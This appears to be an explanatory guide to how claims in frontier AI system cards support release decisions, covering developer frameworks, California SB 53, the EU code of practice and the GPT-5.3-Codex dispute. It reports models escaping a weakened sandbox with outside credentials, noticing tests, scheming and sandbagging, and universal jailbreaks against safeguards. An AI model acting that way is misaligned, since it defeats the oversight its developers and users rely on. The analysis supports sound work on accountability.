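# Which claims in frontier model system cards support release decisions

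## What a system card is and when a claim supports a release

A system card is the document in which an AI developer describes what the model it is releasing can do, how people tested it, what they found and which safeguards surround it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish system cards, usually around the time of the release. Outside parties sometimes test the model as well, but the card is still the developer's account of its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and Frontier Design tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

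Some statements in a system card justify the decision to release the model. If one of them is false, the developer should have done something else, such as holding the model back. Most statements don't serve this purpose, and developers seldom indicate which ones do. To identify them, a reader needs a rule to check the card against. The first model cards had no such rule.

### From two pages to three hundred

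*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every machine learning model should come with a record of one to two pages. The proposal responded to cases like commercial face recognition, where researchers found only after the software was in use that it made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The template had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper includes completed examples for two small models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

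Model cards were meant mostly to inform decisions made by people other than the developer, such as a software firm choosing a component, an organisation considering the technology, or a policymaker. None of the card's nine sections calls for a justification of the release. Cards for ordinary models still serve the same purpose, though often poorly. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating model cards automatically, cites a 2024 analysis of a large number of cards in which evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete.

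"System card" originally meant something different from "model card". NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes system cards as disclosures about how a whole AI system, often several models working together, performs a task. Promptfoo, a vendor of AI testing tools, traces the term from researchers at Meta to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Developers now use the names loosely. For example, Google DeepMind calls its short document for Gemini 3 Pro a model card and puts most of the safety argument in a separate report.

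After GPT-4, system cards changed in purpose as well as length. Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from four developers in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI relied on examples of harm and descriptions of countermeasures, and admitted that some of the countermeasures were brittle. In the GPT-4o card, it graded the model in each risk category. Anthropic's 124-page Claude 4 card covered alignment tests, biological and other weapons risks, autonomy, cybersecurity and outside assessments, and tied them to the company's safety policy. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

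### From a rule to a release

A modern system card refers to a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards and decisions they require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026), a model at High needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment, while a model at Critical also needs safeguards during development.

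Next, OpenAI's staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The threshold determination follows, which is the finding that the model has or has not reached a given level. Under OpenAI's framework, this is a holistic judgement based on all the available evidence, including how robust the test methods were, and not the result of a formula. The determination sets which safeguards are required under the rule, and the last step before release is to decide whether the safeguards in place meet that requirement.

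OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, shows this whole chain in a few lines. OpenAI treats all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none reaches High in AI self-improvement. The company has therefore put safeguards in place "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". OpenAI reached a different determination in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it concluded that its next flagship met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. This means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step. That finding required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards during development and before release.

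### The test

A statement in a system card is a supporting claim if the developer's stated rule would have called for a different release decision if it were false, alone or together with others. The test is to suppose the statement is false, keep everything else the same, and check whether the rule would then have required the developer to withhold the model, restrict who can use it or add safeguards. If so, the statement supports the release. Otherwise it is incidental.

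The introduction to the GPT-5.6 system card says that no model reaches High in AI self-improvement. This is a supporting claim because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have required safeguards for that risk if Sol had reached High. The introduction also describes Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient of the three models. That is not a supporting claim, because the framework's requirements would be the same if Terra were faster.

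Two recent proposals come close to this test. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) advises anyone reporting on an AI product to begin with the proposed action and "the exact claim required to justify it", and to end with what would change the decision. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as a model's benchmark score, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is safe enough or below a threshold. It counts a claim as normative if its authors use it to argue for a deployment decision, a threshold crossing or the adequacy of a safeguard.

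The falsity test usually gives the same answer as Vishwarupe and colleagues' approach, but it is based on the developer's rule rather than the argument in the system card. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to be sufficient, so OpenAI's claim that the GPT-5.6 safeguards are its most robust yet doesn't support the release, even though it sounds like a justification. Conversely, if a framework sets a numerical limit, a score reported without comment can decide the release.

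### Where the test needs care

The main difficulty in judging whether a claim supports a release is that either of two claims may be enough on its own. Before its rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed deployment if the model's capabilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. The wording appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Suppose a system card claims both that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon and that the safeguards would stop it from helping if it could. If only one of these claims is false, the other still justifies the release. Each claim therefore seems incidental when tested alone, even though the release depends on at least one of them being true.

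So the two claims must be tested together. If both are false, the rule forbids the release, and each counts as a supporting claim as a member of the pair. The group must be as small as possible, meaning that the rule would allow the release if any one claim in it were true. Otherwise a claim about the model's price would count as supporting even though it makes no difference, since the rule also forbids the release when the price is wrong, the model is dangerous and the safeguards are useless.

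Readers can also overlook the direction of an error. If "Sol is High in cybersecurity" is false because Sol is really below High, OpenAI did more than its rule required. If it is false because Sol is really at Critical, OpenAI did too little. The release therefore depends on the claim that Sol is *no higher* than High, and a reader should restate it that way before testing it.

The test also gives clearer answers about determinations than about the results behind them. In an exercise for the Mythos 5.2 card, expert teams worked for 16 hours on biological scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz, in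 *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but complained, fairly, that nobody outside could tell what higher number would have changed it. The determination that the model has not reached the threshold easily passes the test, but the test can't settle whether the 15-day estimate does, because Anthropic didn't say what figure would have changed its judgement.

Finally, a claim supports a particular release. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable is broadly available, and its classifiers (programs that screen requests) block tasks such as writing exploits, along with most biology research. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives organisations access to it mainly through verification programmes. The claim that the classifiers work therefore supports releasing Fable, while the case for releasing Mythos depends in large part on the claim that the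 verification programmes admit the right people.

### Three things "support" can mean

When someone says that a release was based on a finding, they may mean that the developer cites the finding as a reason, that the framework makes it a condition of release, or that it influenced the people who made the decision. A finding often fits all three meanings, but it can fit one without the others.

The reasons a developer cites for a release are in the system card. Meta, for example, presents its report on the model Muse Spark as the evidence that informed the launch. The conditions for release have to be worked out from the developer's framework, and the falsity test is one way to do that. Comparing the cited reasons with these conditions shows whether the developer has called a test decisive when its framework gives that test no role, or omitted a finding its framework requires.

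The public mostly can't see what persuaded the decision makers. Under Anthropic's older policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination from an internal Capability Report. They then shared the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A public system card may match that internal record closely or only in outline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules now require companies to give their reasons for proceeding, but the reasons a company gives a regulator may not be the ones that persuaded its decision makers. Calling a claim "supporting" under this test therefore means that it relates to the framework's conditions, not that it influenced anyone's decision.

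### The kinds of supporting claim

The simplest kind of claim is that a capability lies below a threshold. For example, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its Critical Capability Levels. This kind of claim assumes that the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do (known as elicitation). If the elicitation was poor, a low score is no evidence of low ability. OpenAI warned in its card for the reasoning model o1 that the results were a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might reveal more. Vishwarupe and colleagues rightly list the sufficiency of the evaluation as a separate type of claim.

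Once a model has crossed a threshold, the release decision depends mainly on its safeguards. Meta found that Muse Spark had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and judged the remaining risk acceptable once they were in place. Not every claim about safeguards supports a release, however. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. The release depends on the claim about robustness, although the drop in blocked requests matters to customers.

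Other claims concern what the model does unprompted. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations to be low. The background to that judgment included a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test. Anthropic concedes that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, so the low rate is weaker evidence that the model will behave safely after release.

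A developer can also rely on both good behaviour and safeguards, and the reader then has to check whether one could replace the other. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment, meaning the model's own disposition to act as intended, as the primary lever against misaligned behaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer against the misbehaviour it detects. A monitor that misses some misbehaviour cannot fully replace a well-behaved model, so on this description the release probably depends on the alignment claim even with monitoring in place.

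Security claims are about whether someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, access limits or monitoring. A claim that safeguards are sufficient therefore assumes that the weights won't be stolen, whether or not the developer says so.

A developer can also argue that a release adds little risk to what already exists, for instance because rival models offer the same help. This argument supports a release only if the framework allows the comparison. Its weakness is that each model released this way becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no developer had to justify in any single card.

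### The safety case

The fullest form of support is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must show that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The method comes from safety-critical industries, where engineers update the document from early development until they retire the system. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence establishes the claim. System cards usually provide plenty of evidence and a conclusion, but leave readers to reconstruct much of the argument. Samadi observes that system cards work as safety cases but rarely use the term.

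In 2025, Google DeepMind published an explicit argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that severe harm would require both stealth at the level of top humans and situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. It concluded from tests that the model lacked at least one of these.

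The falsity test shows that the case doesn't depend on either finding alone. If the model turned out to be stealthy, its lack of awareness would still support the case, and if it turned out to be aware, its lack of stealth would. But if the premise that harm requires both abilities were false, the case would fail.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, used two accidents to challenge that premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 an erroneous software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both required only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls, without any stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion the reviewers set as the financial threshold for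 severe harm, but the CrowdStrike crash is enough to support their point, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

The paired findings were little better supported. The reviewers judged that the tests only weakly confirmed that the model lacked either ability in real deployment. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Sandbagging could invalidate both sets of tests at once, so neither finding is a reliable safeguard if the other is wrong.

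*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the argument also relied on an unstated assumption of human oversight. That arguably makes it a control case (the model could not do harm because people would stop it), though it was labelled an inability case. Even so, Barrett and colleagues found it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and this explicitness let them find its faults. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.

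### An invented card, sorted

The company, rule and card in this example are invented. The company's framework covers biology and cybersecurity. The company may make a model generally available only if, in each area, the model is below the High threshold or the safeguards would prevent serious misuse. If a model is High in either area, the company must also secure the weights against organised criminals. The company's system card for the model contains eight statements.

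1. *"The model answers 91% of questions correctly on a graduate-level science exam."* Incidental. The rule does not mention the exam, and no other score would move the model across a threshold that the company has tied to it.

2. *"The model does not reach the High threshold in cybersecurity."* Supporting, but only as half of a pair. If it is false, the release can still go ahead on the strength of the hacking classifiers.

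3. *"Our classifiers would prevent serious misuse of the model for hacking."* The other half. If it is false, the model is still below High and the rule asks for no safeguards. If the model is High *and* the classifiers fail, the company may not release it generally.

4. *"The model reaches the High threshold in biology."* Incidental, surprisingly. If it is false, the rule demands less of the company. The statement matters because it switches on the requirements for biology safeguards and for security.

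5. *"Our biology safeguards would prevent serious misuse."* Supporting by itself. The model is High in biology, so the company has no second route to a general release.

6. *"Outside experts attacked the biology safeguards for 400 hours and found no general way past them."* This one needs splitting. Had the experts found a way past, the company could hardly have called the safeguards sufficient, so that half is supporting. The number of hours is harder to place. At 380 nothing changes and at 4 the finding is nearly worthless, but the company has not said where between them its confidence would have gone.

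7. *"Our security would stop organised criminals from stealing the weights."* Supporting by itself, again because the model is High in biology.

8. *"Rival models already give comparable help with biology."* Incidental under this rule, which makes no allowance for what rivals have released. It may still have been the argument that persuaded the chief executive, and nobody could learn that from the card.

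## What laws and company policies require the documents to say

A real developer has usually written itself a much longer framework than the invented company's one short rule, and it also releases models in places where the law requires it to publish or report certain things. California's law and the EU's code of practice both let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but require it to disclose that decision. They differ in how much it must disclose and to whom.

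### California: a summary at deployment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's archive of AI laws includes the full text as *California SB 53* (2025). The act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

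A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. For smaller developers, the report covers mostly practical details, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its own framework. A system card that contains all this information satisfies the law.

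None of these items is a reason for releasing the model. A developer could summarise its tests, report that the model did alarmingly well at hacking, and still release it without omitting anything the report must contain. Only a separate clause could block that release. It requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, which must describe how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews both when it decides to deploy. Releasing the model breaks the law if the framework rules it out, but may not if the framework is vague. The falsity test therefore has some legal weight in California, because a developer whose supporting claim turns out to be false may have broken the law as well as its own policy.

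The law requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to using outside testers, but a developer that used none can report that and still comply.

Under the act, a "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Developers needn't count information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The last statement on the invented card, that rival models already give comparable help, would therefore not exclude a risk from this definition.

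Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they followed their framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, doubts that this deters a company like OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. The article presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses several developers of breaking their commitments.

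The transparency report covers only models that a developer makes available to others. For models used inside the company, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

### The EU: a justification, but mostly for the regulator

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the justification that California does not. Signing the code is optional, and developers can either use it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act or show compliance another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Those duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

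The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the rules on releases. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's ability or people find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must not go ahead. It must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

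The signatory explains all this in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Under "Reasons for proceeding", the report must contain:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it.

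The requirement to list such conditions comes close to the falsity test. Mowshowitz complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what result would have changed the Mythos 5.2 card's conclusion. A signatory has to tell the AI Office at least part of this. But it could list future events, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable, without saying which of today's test results would most undermine its conclusion if they were wrong. If a listed condition occurs, the company has to update the report.

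The Model Report must also include every evaluation result relevant to the risks, a description of how the signatory elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If no independent evaluator took part, the signatory must justify that.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days late, but only if the company promptly sends an interim report that includes its reasons for releasing the model. The regulator may therefore have those reasons about three weeks before it has the full evidence.

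The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the company can remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it doesn't have to include the reasons for proceeding. A thin system card is therefore weak evidence that the company's justification was thin, since the AI Office may have a fuller version. The usefulness of that version depends on whether the office has enough people to scrutinise it. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

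### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Gallagher, it requires frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, as SB 53 does. Unlike SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 requires audits.

An audit lets someone other than the developer examine the records. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework can only be as strict as that framework, and Gallagher expects companies with easy frameworks to pass. State rules also may not last, because in March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws. It did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

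### OpenAI's rule

These laws rely heavily on the companies' own rules, so the wording of those rules matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as one that significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical as one that brings a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process by itself when connected to the right equipment. Because the baseline for High is fixed at 2021, a developer can't argue that its model falls short of High on the grounds that last year's models were nearly as good.

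A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it and suitable security controls while OpenAI is still developing it. The detailed requirements vary, and for AI self-improvement the framework lists only security controls at the High level. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of catastrophe starts much lower, at more than 50 people killed or gravely injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address smaller harms, but a determination that the risk of severe harm is sufficiently low doesn't by itself cover an attack that kills 200 people, which meets California's definition.

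OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews a report on safeguards alongside the Capabilities Report, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company also promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, but that promise doesn't cover the group's advice or leadership's reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

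OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the existing thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, the month it applied its thresholds to GPT-6.2, the company described a more gradual process. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company has also introduced safety cases.

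### Anthropic's rule, before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put in place the safeguards that a model's capabilities required. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, dropped that commitment.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, stressed competition instead, telling *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't bind itself alone while rivals were "blazing ahead".

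Karnofsky's point applies to any developer with a strict rule. The developer has the most reason to err in its own favour on the claims that support a release. Loosening the rule reduces that incentive, but it also makes it harder to hold the developer to its claims. If a policy no longer requires a pause when safeguards fall short, the statement "our safeguards are adequate" could be false without changing the decision required under the policy. Fewer claims then pass the falsity test, although the model is no safer.

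Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has assessed the overall risk across its models in periodic Risk Reports, which its system cards refer to. A card may therefore conclude that the risk is low without giving the full argument, so readers need to consult the Risk Report and check which models it covers. If the report is older than the new model, the release also depends on a claim that nothing about the new model changes the earlier conclusion, and that claim deserves as much attention as the report itself.

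Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, Anthropic could break the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking California law.

OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but adds that this includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". For both companies, then, the requirements for a release may depend on which document the reader consults.

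### Google DeepMind's rule and the question of what counts as new

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based on Critical Capability Levels. The company also commits to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A release can therefore depend on the claim that an update is too small to need new tests.

That claim became harder to defend on 12 February 2026, when Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that the update had passed further safety evaluations.

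Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, this time with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Even if that inference is wrong, the score alone makes it hard to argue that performance had not materially increased. Because the claim was that the update needed no new report, readers had no separate card to check.

xAI has tried something more definite, a numerical limit on how often a model may lie in tests.

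### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model was High, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three main hacking tests.

The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by skipping a safeguard its own framework requires at that level. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

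For models that are High in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The column listing the requirements says these safeguards are "for large-scale internal deployment" and adds no further condition. The column describing the risk, however, refers to a model getting past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

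The Midas Project read the list literally, to mean that any model rated High in cybersecurity needs the safeguards. OpenAI argued that the condition in the risk column also applies to the list, so a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy. In the card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

The framework's plain wording favours the critics, though OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework presents the safeguards as specific to the risks beside them, and this risk involves autonomy.

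The other safeguards in the same list apply to every High model, and nobody reads the risk column as making exceptions to them. The framework also covers long-range autonomy separately, where it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. The cybersecurity entry would add little if it, too, applied only to autonomous models. In April 2025, long before the dispute, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treated cybersecurity as the only category that triggers such safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the documents unambiguous, and according to Gallagher, so did Mowshowitz and the safety researcher Steven Adler.

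The choice of reading changes which claims OpenAI needed:

| Claim | The critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards against misuse are sufficient | Needed | Needed |
| Security is good enough for a High model | Needed | Needed |
| Safeguards against misalignment are in place for large-scale internal use | Needed | Needed only if the model has long-range autonomy |
| The model lacks long-range autonomy | Makes no difference | Enough to excuse missing misalignment safeguards |

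On OpenAI's reading, either of the last two claims would have been enough. But OpenAI conceded in the card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a report on internal deployment safeguards. Its case therefore depended on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. On the critics' reading, that claim did not help, and OpenAI needed the other one, which its admission about monitoring undercut.

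The evidence about autonomy was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to the card, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes it harder to accept, without a proper test, that the model lacks long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove the model could run an attack unaided.

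OpenAI also used two different burdens of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it accepted a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

Much of the public argument overlooked the words "internal deployment". The disputed entry covers large-scale use of the model by OpenAI's own staff, so the sale to customers could have complied with it even if the internal use did not. This wouldn't necessarily help OpenAI in California, where the duty to follow a published framework has no exception for internal use. But it means the claim about autonomy mainly supported a decision to use the model inside the company, and companies don't normally explain such decisions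 to the public.

For the release to customers, the claim about misuse safeguards, which both sides' readings required, mattered more. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a safeguard across many different requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. Given up to 200 attempts, that jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. OpenAI judged the risk sufficiently minimised, mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, it would still detect and act against people who used them, and it could fix the ones that came to light. The institute's result weakens the first reason, even allowing for its unusual expertise. The other two depend on how quickly OpenAI catches people using jailbreaks, which is harder to judge from the card.

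SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements that were honest and reasonable, but the penalty for failing to comply with one's own framework has no matching exception. A court that adopted the critics' reading could therefore excuse what OpenAI wrote in the card and still penalise what it did. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the dispute doesn't seem to have led to a public ruling. In July 2026, after some of OpenAI's models went rogue, experts questioned whether the company had complied with the same safeguard, as reported in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

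### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. Printing the six universal jailbreaks would have let attackers use OpenAI's findings. Details of how a company protects its weights could help a thief, and a description of its training methods could help a competitor. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may train on the answers. OpenAI says one of its biology question sets is uncontaminated because it has never been published.

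Both sets of rules let developers withhold some information from the public. Under SB 53, a developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. EU signatories can trim the public summary, but they must give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions unless national security law requires them.

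The EU code also enables some outside checking without full publication. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one that has already passed the process. A company normally can't delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Critics reply that secrecy leaves companies to judge their own work. Gallagher also objects that companies write the standard they are judged against. She points to financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53 for not being more prescriptive, because AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. That is a fair argument against putting test scores into a statute, but it isn't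 a reason for a company to be vague about its own rule.

Developers also leave out more than the usual reasons for secrecy justify. A company can withhold the details of a jailbreak and still tell readers which claims its decision depended on. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the central question was whether one line in a public policy applied to the model. Answering it would have revealed no secrets to attackers or competitors, and OpenAI could have settled it by revising that line before the release.

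## How an outside reader can assess the evidence

A reader who knows a company's rule for releasing models can tell which claims a release depends on, but still has to judge whether those claims are true. Although outsiders usually can't rerun the tests and often can't see the questions, they can learn a good deal by tracing each supporting claim back to its evidence.

### Checking one claim

Several of the procedure's seven steps match items in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025).

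1. Find the exact claim. Copy the developer's own words, including the threshold and any hedge. "The model does not reach High" is about the model. "We found no evidence that the model reaches High" is about a search, and the less thorough the search, the easier it is to say.

2. Find the test that is supposed to support it. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below even its early-warning level for helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the tests as multiple-choice questions on virology, laboratory work and weapons-related knowledge, plus open-ended questions that experts assessed. Good answers to such questions may or may not help anyone build a weapon, so the developer also needs an argument connecting the two. Look as well for parts of the claim with no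 test behind them. According to the same list, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risk but not for chemical risk.

3. Check which version of the model the developer tested, and with which safeguards on. An early version may be weaker than the one customers get. To find out what a model can do, testers should switch the safeguards off or get round them, because a refusal looks like a wrong answer. To find out whether the safeguards work, they need the version that customers will use. Removing safeguards can also damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues mention two tests on which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

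4. Check the elicitation. In an invented example from STREAM, one model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools). It scores 63.7% when it also gets more time and the testers keep the best of five attempts. A developer that published only the 47.3% would be accurate and would still understate the model by 16 points. Look for the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the limits on time and length. A phrase like "custom fine-tuning" is nearly useless without a description of the data and method.

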